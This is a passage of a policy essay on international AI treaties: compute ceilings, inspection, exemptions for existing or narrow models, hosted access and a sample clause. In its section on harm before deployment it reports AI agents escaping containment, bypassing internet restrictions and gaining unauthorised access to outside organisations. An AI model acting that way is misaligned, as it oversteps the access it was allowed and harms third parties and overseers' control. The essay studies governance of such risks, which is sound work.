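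A monitor that can tell training from inference would miss this work, since it looks like any other inference. Scher considers having software read the requests that people and AI agents send to a model, and its answers, to detect forbidden research. But a request to make a program run faster could come from someone designing a better AI or from a weather forecaster. The software would have to judge what the request was for, which a limit on development was supposed to make unnecessary.

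Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments would need more invasive controls, covering inference as well as training, once developers had models that could substantially automate AI research. Their draft concentrates on training because they hoped to halt AI development before that point. A government adopting it now would have less reason to think that limits on training were enough.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a gentler proposal that has a similar problem. It suggests slowing development by limiting the share of its computing power that a company can use to make models more capable. Companies would log what their chips were doing, and auditors would check the logs. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of the total, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. Customers would keep their services, and developers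 could continue some research.

The auditors would have to separate research on capabilities from other research. An experiment that makes a model better at following instructions might belong in either category. Dean and Larsen propose a way to draw the line, and think extra safeguards could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to slow a company down, but it would be less reassuring to a government that feared what a rival might do with the research auditors missed.

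Such a limit would also slow progress by less than the figures suggest. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computing power)⁰·⁴⁵.

If research labour and the company's total computing power stay the same, cutting the share of computing power used for research from 66 to 20 percent slows progress to (20/66)⁰·⁴⁵, or about 58 percent, of its former speed. The formula is a simplification, but it illustrates why a company can lose most of its research computing power without its progress slowing by more than half.

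### A ceiling that loses its meaning

A limit in FLOP restrains what models can do only while a given amount of computation produces roughly the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

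Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

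In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computation. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation. MIRI's ceiling is also a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so the disclosure does not show that today's frontier models would fit under it.

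The ceiling on training compute would probably not last. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what 10²⁶ achieves now in 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). At tenfold a year, it would take two. The technical body could keep lowering the ceiling, but lowering it threefold a year would bring it down to 10²² after the same 4.2 years, and sixteen unmonitored chips can perform that many operations in a week. Inspectors would then have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary people's computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, even though research is difficult to check.

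OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. This would account for improved algorithms, which a count of operations does not. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithmic measure OpenAI published had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. A limit designed around the earlier trend could have been outdated within months.

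But pretraining loss leaves out the later training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, as Kaplan points out. Developers could also manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on loss would be useful alongside other measures. A further drawback for rival governments is that someone must run the model on an agreed text to measure its loss, whereas inspectors can estimate computation from the chips.

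Daley notes that models can also gain new capabilities without a new training run, if a developer lets a model reason for longer before it answers or runs many copies on one problem. Under MIRI's draft, a state could devote every chip in its monitored data centres to running an existing model on a weapons problem and still be within the limits on training.

### What the inspectors would learn

The draft would require developers to reveal the secrets they guard most closely. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to give the technical body access to all of its training code and data, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run. To protect these secrets, the draft would require supervised access and forbid inspectors to take data away, but these rules can't stop a Chinese engineer from remembering a clever technique in an American company's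 code, or an American engineer from remembering one in a Chinese company's code.

Less detailed reports would be safer, but Daley warns that even these can reveal a lot when collected over time. A series of statements about chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. Governments must also consider what a future AI system could work out from reports a rival has stored. Closer monitoring can therefore make governments less willing to accept an agreement, even when it helps detect cheating.

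Anthropic's dealings with METR show how sensitive this information is, even between organisations that cooperate willingly. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers.

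METR saw the evidence and could still publish its main conclusions, so there is some hope for an agreement in which a trusted body examines the details and tells governments only whether a rival is complying. But readers of the report have to trust METR's judgement, because they cannot check most of the evidence behind it. The US and Chinese governments would find it much harder to agree on a body that both trusted that much.

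### Harm before anyone uses the model

Loss of control provides a separate reason to restrict development, since it can happen before a model has any users.

Developers increasingly train models by having them take actions, such as writing and running programs and using other software. A model in training can therefore affect the outside world if the developer fails to contain it. In September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company also decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI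 says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

Reaching a chatbot is very far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI was able to stop the work. But no rule about customers or applications would have covered the incident, since the model was still in training. A peaceful-use exemption would not have helped either, because OpenAI had no hostile purpose.

Two incidents during the summer did affect other organisations. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the European Union's AI Office asked both companies how they secure, test and monitor their models, after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient.

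The inquiry has exposed a possible gap in the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, but it also exempts research, and lawyers say this exemption covers testing. The AI Office might reply that a test is no longer just research once the agent is inside another company's computers. The dispute was unresolved in early December, when formal investigations appeared imminent. They could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

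This dispute matters to anyone drafting a treaty about loss of control. Exempting research could exempt the most dangerous stage, even though research sounds like an obvious peaceful use to protect. A company testing an unfamiliar model knows less about how it will behave than a company selling a model it has already tested.

These incidents support rules about development, but not necessarily a limit on its scale. OpenAI responded by improving containment, and an agreement could require every developer to do the same. Scher and colleagues would regard this as inadequate for superintelligence, because people might not survive a containment failure long enough to learn from it. The choice between rules on containment and testing and a ceiling on scale therefore depends largely on whether one expects the first serious failures to be small and recoverable or expects the first one to be unsurvivable.

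### Objections to a non-proliferation regime

Some critics reject the idea of controlling AI the way governments control nuclear material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and the strategic value of AI increases gradually, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

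Because AI has so many uses, a limit on development would sacrifice many beneficial ones, but it could still work because it doesn't require telling peaceful uses from dangerous ones. The essay's point about ingredients is a stronger objection. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make equivalents of their own. Better algorithms also let people do more with the same chips each year, whereas plutonium doesn't become more powerful. MIRI's draft would track chips more closely than today's export controls do, and with China's cooperation, but both trends would still make the limit harder to enforce.

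Because the value of AI increases gradually, there is no natural place for negotiators to put the ceiling, and 10²⁴ FLOP will look arbitrary to anyone who wants a different number. But it also means that a small violation brings only a small advantage, so an agreement can still work if inspectors miss a few. The essay allows that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, though it calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. MIRI takes the possibility seriously enough to design a treaty around it. Much of the disagreement over non-proliferation is about whether superintelligence would give such a lead.

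The essay instead recommends standards bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization and existing regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration. These work well when countries share an interest in safety, as they do when aircraft cross borders. They could help with faulty medical software or careless testing, but they are less suited to restraining a government that believes it will gain by secretly breaking the rules.

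Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that society can adapt. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They consider societal resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

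Resilience is a strong objection to the argument from indistinguishability, because it offers an alternative to restricting either use or development. A hospital that patches its software is safer from attackers whether or not they use a frontier model. The hospital doesn't need to know what anyone's model is for, and no foreign inspector has to visit a data centre. Countries can also strengthen their own defences without waiting for a treaty.

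Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper than the defences against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have better tools for a while. This reply is reasonable, but it is stronger for some dangers than for others. Software companies can often send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Nobody knows whether resilience would help at all against a superintelligence that wanted to disempower humanity.

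### One option among several

Restrictions on development do not follow from indistinguishability alone. In addition to the three premises, an advocate has to argue that the main danger comes from models nobody has trained yet, and that preventing it is worth losing the benefits of those models. Without those two claims, a government could accept that peaceful and dangerous uses look the same and still choose to punish misuse, control access or improve its defences.

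For misuse, those choices are often better. People already have models that can help with missiles and exploits, so a ceiling on future training would mainly keep the problem from getting worse. That could still be valuable, particularly for biological weapons, where more capable models might overcome obstacles that stop today's users. But a ceiling would have to be paired with measures against misuse of existing models, and it would also deprive defenders of better tools.

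The case for acting during development is much stronger for loss of control, because a rule that applies only once a model has customers may start too late. This supports, at a minimum, rules on containment and testing. Justifying a ceiling like MIRI's also requires believing that containment will fail and that the failure could be irreversible. Governments that believe this should want the ceiling even if someone invents a perfect way to tell civilian AI from military AI.

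## Exemptions that do not depend on telling uses apart

An agreement can protect peaceful uses without determining the purpose of each use. It can limit something inspectors can check, such as which model a data centre is running, and allow every use within that limit. Some weapons work will then be allowed too, and negotiators have to decide whether to accept that.

| Clause | What stays free | What an inspector checks |
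|---|---|---|
| Permit existing models | Running any model that developers finished before a cut-off date | That data centres run permitted models and do not train stronger ones |
| Exempt narrow systems | Building and running systems within a limit on subject, size, generality or autonomy | Training data, operations used in training, or test results |
| Share hosted access | Using frontier models on another country's computers | That the operator guards the weights and serves every party on the agreed terms |
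| Create a joint operator | Using models that an international body trains | That nobody else trains a frontier model |

### Keeping the models that already exist

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would stop developers from training stronger models but allow existing ones to stay in use. People could, for example, keep using the versions of ChatGPT that existed when the agreement began. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely.

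Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish running a model from training one. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data when training a model than when running one. A data centre with slow cables between its chips can therefore run models for users but can't train a large one. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work. Slow cables would no longer prevent training if someone found a way to train well over them, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such methods.

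A stricter rule would let large clusters run only approved models, which Scher lists among 28 ways to enforce a research ban. Chips could enforce this rule by checking a model's fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the model's file. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A treaty body would publish the fingerprints of approved models, and a secure part of each chip would calculate the fingerprint of any model the owner loaded and block it if it was not on the list. An inspector would learn which model was running but nothing about the requests sent to it.

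Exact fingerprints would be a nuisance for ordinary customers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own scans gives it a new fingerprint, and so does a company that rounds off the weights to make the model cheaper to run. The treaty body would soon have a backlog if it had to approve every version, but if customers could alter approved models freely, some could restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out. MIRI's draft leaves small amounts of fine-tuning unregulated, so adding a strict list of approved models would mean either regulating that fine-tuning or weakening the list.

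The hardware is not ready either. Scher and colleagues think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years of developing secure enough mechanisms, provided inspectors were already tracking the chips. The draft also allows for chips that its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. Both members would have to agree to do so, but a third country might still object to its hospitals relying on chips that the Council could switch off.

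In return, a participating state keeps the AI services it already has and can go on buying chips. The draft presumes approval for sales of AI chips to parties and refusal for sales to everyone else. Outsiders could still rent chips or use models in other countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest banning this too if necessary. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The Executive Council could also cap yearly world production of AI chips, leaving room to replace old ones and expand modestly.

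A cut-off date would give every developer a reason to finish its largest training run before that date. Negotiators could weaken this incentive by choosing a date in the past, such as the day talks began, but companies might then have to withdraw models that customers already relied on.

The main weakness is that existing models may already be dangerous, especially because they now speed up AI research. A treaty body could leave the models that are best at AI research off its list of exempt models. But those models are also likely to be the best at ordinary programming, so excluding them would lose much of the benefit the exemption is meant to protect. The body also could not recall open-weight models, which people could run on clusters too small to monitor.

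### What would count as narrow

Countries would give up less if they could also build new systems for particular jobs. MIRI's draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and task-specific robots, as long as the research does not advance general abilities. Its technical body could approve training runs above the normal ceiling for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety tests. The head of that body would decide which activities were safe. Either the United States or China could veto the decision, so a rival government could block a company's application to train a large medical model.

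The word "narrow" needs a definition that an inspector can apply. There are at least four candidates:

- Subject. The developer trains the system only on, say, protein sequences or pictures of roads. An inspector can examine the training data.
- Training scale. The system uses less than a set number of operations. This is the easiest limit to check, but it reveals nothing about what the system learned.
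- Generality. The system does badly on tests outside its field. An inspector can run the tests, but a developer could train a system to fail them.
- Autonomy. The system gives advice and leaves people to act on it. This depends heavily on the software around a model, so an inspector can't establish it from the weights.

These definitions can classify the same system differently. A self-driving car acts without waiting for instructions, so it is highly autonomous, but MIRI's draft mentions self-driving vehicles as a candidate for exemption because driving is a limited task. A general-purpose chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy but can handle a wide range of tasks.

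Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, proposes a test that combines three qualities in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time, and that developers should instead build tools that lack at least one of these qualities. A program that predicts protein shapes can far outperform any human and still be a tool, because it can do little else and does not act autonomously.

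An exemption for AI tools would leave much useful AI untouched. It works best for systems that are clearly limited to one subject, since teaching a protein model to negotiate contracts would take extensive new training. It works less well for a general model that counts as a tool only because it lacks autonomy. A customer can write a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it as new instructions and lets it use other software. The model would then act for long periods without supervision, although its weights would be the same as when an inspector approved it.

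Research on narrow systems is also hard to separate from research on general ones. Many protein models use the same transformer design as language models, so a way to train a protein model on less data might also improve a chatbot. Under MIRI's draft, a research division would answer scientists' questions about such cases. It could also change which research is restricted as circumstances changed, so a laboratory might begin a permitted project and find it restricted a year later.

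### Narrow models can still be dangerous

Specialised biology models meet all four definitions of narrowness. The largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' filtering experiments used about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so MIRI's draft would have let the developers train it without telling anyone. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could train it in about four days at the chip speed the draft estimates.

Such a model may still help someone design a pathogen. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe point out that a laboratory could redirect a drug-discovery model to this purpose without any outward sign of military work. An experiment by Urbina and colleagues had already shown that a chemistry program needs little redirection to design nerve agents.

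An exemption written for a treaty about loss of control would therefore not suit one about biological weapons. A weapon-maker may even prefer a specialised model to a general one trained only on text about biology. Negotiators worried about this could require a licence to train a model of any size on the sequences of listed viruses and their close relatives. Inspectors could compare the training data with the list without having to establish what the model was for. The burden would fall mostly on vaccine researchers, and a secret project could still use a few chips to train a model on public sequences.

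### Listing forbidden abilities

Legislators could also name the abilities that make a system too dangerous and leave all other systems unrestricted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill has not become law.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

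The bill would also ban any system with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or even possess such a system. The criminal penalties would extend to reckless violations, and Stan reports a maximum sentence of 20 years. An opinion article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), argues that AI already in use has these traits. One trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do both.

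Reason opposes the bill, but its reading of these two traits is convincing. Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for many flaws, and it would be hard for Anthropic to argue that its models do not accelerate AI research. The sponsors might not mind, since they want to halt work on the most advanced systems. But ordinary users could lose tools they rely on, because the teacher's lesson planner may run on the same weights as the hacking tool, and a ban on possessing those weights would remove both.

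Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, objected to the sponsors' plan on the day they announced it, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He favours a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but considers a permanent ban by one country excessive.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary by Sanders and Casar, suggests that some models could remain in use once dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, had been removed under the new agency's supervision. Nobody has shown how to remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to repair software, though this would be a good solution if it were possible. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, so its definitions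 might eventually be used in a treaty.

The traits would need to be measurable for that purpose. An inspector cannot measure "could lead to", but a treaty could instead forbid models that complete more than a certain share of a fixed set of research tasks without help. Owners would still be uncertain, because a permitted model might exceed the limit and become illegal, without any change to its weights, if users discovered a better way to prompt it.

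### Hosted access as a treaty benefit

Countries that train frontier models could promise other countries access to them while keeping the weights at home. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one way to encourage states to join. An agreement could go further and give every party a right to hosted access, with rules on price, safeguards and when service can be refused.

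Hosted access resembles selling reactor fuel to a country that has no enrichment plant. The buyer gets electricity, and the seller keeps the equipment that could also make bomb material. A country with hosted access gets a model's answers but can't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Inspectors would spend most of their time with the model's host, checking its security and whether it served every party on the agreed terms.

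A buyer of hosted model access is more exposed to a cutoff than a buyer of reactor fuel. A reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, and a country can store spare fuel. Hosted access stops as soon as the operator blocks it, and a buyer cannot stockpile answers to questions that have not come up yet. A government that had rebuilt its tax office and hospitals around a foreign model could lose both services within hours.

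Even the Pentagon worried that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. A foreign government has more reason to worry, because the American government may demand the cut-off. Iran's insistence on enriching its own uranium shows how much some states will endure to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, even if they also have other motives.

The IAEA partly protects countries against political cut-offs of nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee access through operators in at least two rival countries, so that no single government could cut off a customer. A country could also keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback. A fallback closer to the frontier would make a cut-off less harmful, but it would also give the country less reason to join the agreement.

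Surveillance is harder to solve. A fuel seller learns roughly how much electricity a reactor will generate, but not what people use it for. The operator of a hosted model, by contrast, can ordinarily read everything that customers send. A government might send medical records or its plans for a trade negotiation, and few foreign ministries would be reassured by the operator's promise not to read them.

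The operator could instead put the model on a sealed server in the buyer's country, much as Claude ran on the Pentagon's isolated systems. The buyer would then have privacy and protection against a sudden cut-off. But the operator would no longer notice if a weapons laboratory began using the server, which is a problem with any arrangement that hides the buyer's requests from the operator. A capable government might also eventually extract the weights.

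Hosted access also restrains only the buyers. The countries that hold the weights could keep using the full model for anything, including weapons research, and would decide how good a version to sell. A state that could not expect to train its own frontier model might still prefer this to no access. A state that hopes to catch up would have to accept permanent dependence on those countries in return for good service.

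### A joint operator or a cartel

An international body could train frontier models itself, much like the one the United States proposed in 1946 to run the dangerous atomic plants. Any large training run outside the body would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. Member states could use the models and, unlike a foreign company's customers, would have a say in how the operator behaved.

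The consultants of 1946 wanted to spread the dangerous plants among countries so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would still have their own. Spreading data centres would offer less protection, because a single site may hold a complete copy of the weights. A government that seized the site could copy them to other computers within hours.

A joint operator would also have to decide whom to serve. Companies already find it hard to sort their customers, and the members of an international body would also disagree over politics. For example, American and Chinese officials would have to settle whether Taiwan's defence ministry could use the model to plan its logistics.

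Joint operation would ease the pressure to hurry if the members had really stopped competing, but it would not remove the danger of losing control. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably pursue human goals, whoever builds it. However, they include a cautious, globally monitored project among the developments that might eventually justify lifting their ban.

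In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of the leading AI states and companies. Its members would agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, but the cartel would not train any models. Military systems might have to carry a cryptographic watermark, run on distinctive hardware or isolated networks, and reason in a way that auditors could follow. Members would audit one another's systems. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards if they wanted military AI or security guarantees from a member.

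The cartel would therefore still have to tell uses apart, and its members would try to do so by adding differences that the technology lacks. Vaynman and Volpe model it on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states that coordinated rules among themselves and set stricter ones for outsiders. India could not buy sensitive technology from the group's members until it won a disputed exemption in 2008. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join the cartel mostly out of self-interest, just as American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets threatened to cost them up to $600 million a year.

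A member would be somewhat more confident that a rival's civilian systems were really civilian, and could display its own military systems to deter attack. But a watermark can only show that a declared military system is military. A government that wants to hide a project will leave the watermark off, or have its engineers use an ordinary commercial model, as the group in Yemen did.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that members of a cartel would be tempted to cheat, but think it could survive if a secret lead could neither last long nor bring a very large advantage, and if the rules did not weaken participants by exposing company secrets. MIRI's draft is based on nearly the opposite expectation, that whoever first builds superintelligence could endanger everyone at once. A cartel makes sense for governments that expect a long competition between roughly equal rivals, but offers little to those that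 fear a single secret project.

### A sample clause, and three people who would use it

A clause that combined several of these ideas might read as follows:

1. Any person may use a listed model for any purpose that other law allows.
2. The technical body shall list every model whose developer finished training it before the date in Annex A. It shall list a newer model if the model passes the tests in Annex B with its safeguards switched off.
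3. Data centres above the size in Annex C shall run only listed models. Inspectors may check which model a data centre is running, but may not read requests or answers.
4. Every party may buy hosted access to listed models on equal terms. No party may cut off another unless the technical body has found a violation and given 90 days' notice.

Other articles would limit training, and the tests in Annex B would cover the abilities that the parties feared most.

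The medicinal chemist could keep using an existing model to improve the compound and analyse the results, and no inspector would see the compound's unpublished structure. A new program for predicting side effects could easily fail a test for help with chemical weapons when its safeguards are off, because, like MegaSyn, it has to recognise poisons. The chemist might still be able to run it legally on a cluster below the size in Annex C, since many specialised programs need little computing power. But this also means that the list would hardly restrain the programs most useful to a poisoner.

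The teacher would notice very little, because existing models can already explain the physics of flight. The main risk is that the teacher's government breaks the agreement, in which case the school could lose its hosted model after 90 days. An open-weight model on the school's computers would keep working.

The weapons designer could also use a listed model. If the designer works for a national laboratory, software for a lawful missile falls within paragraph 1, and the clause protects it as fully as the teacher's lesson. A designer for an armed group under an embargo would be breaking other laws. Inspectors who cannot read requests would not find out, but the company that hosts the model might. The company could close the group's account, because paragraph 3 does not stop operators from screening their own customers and paragraph 4 protects only states, not individual users, from being cut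 off. The group could then move to an open-weight model on a small cluster.

Negotiators could make this harder by letting inspectors read requests, but the inspectors would then have to judge what each one was for.
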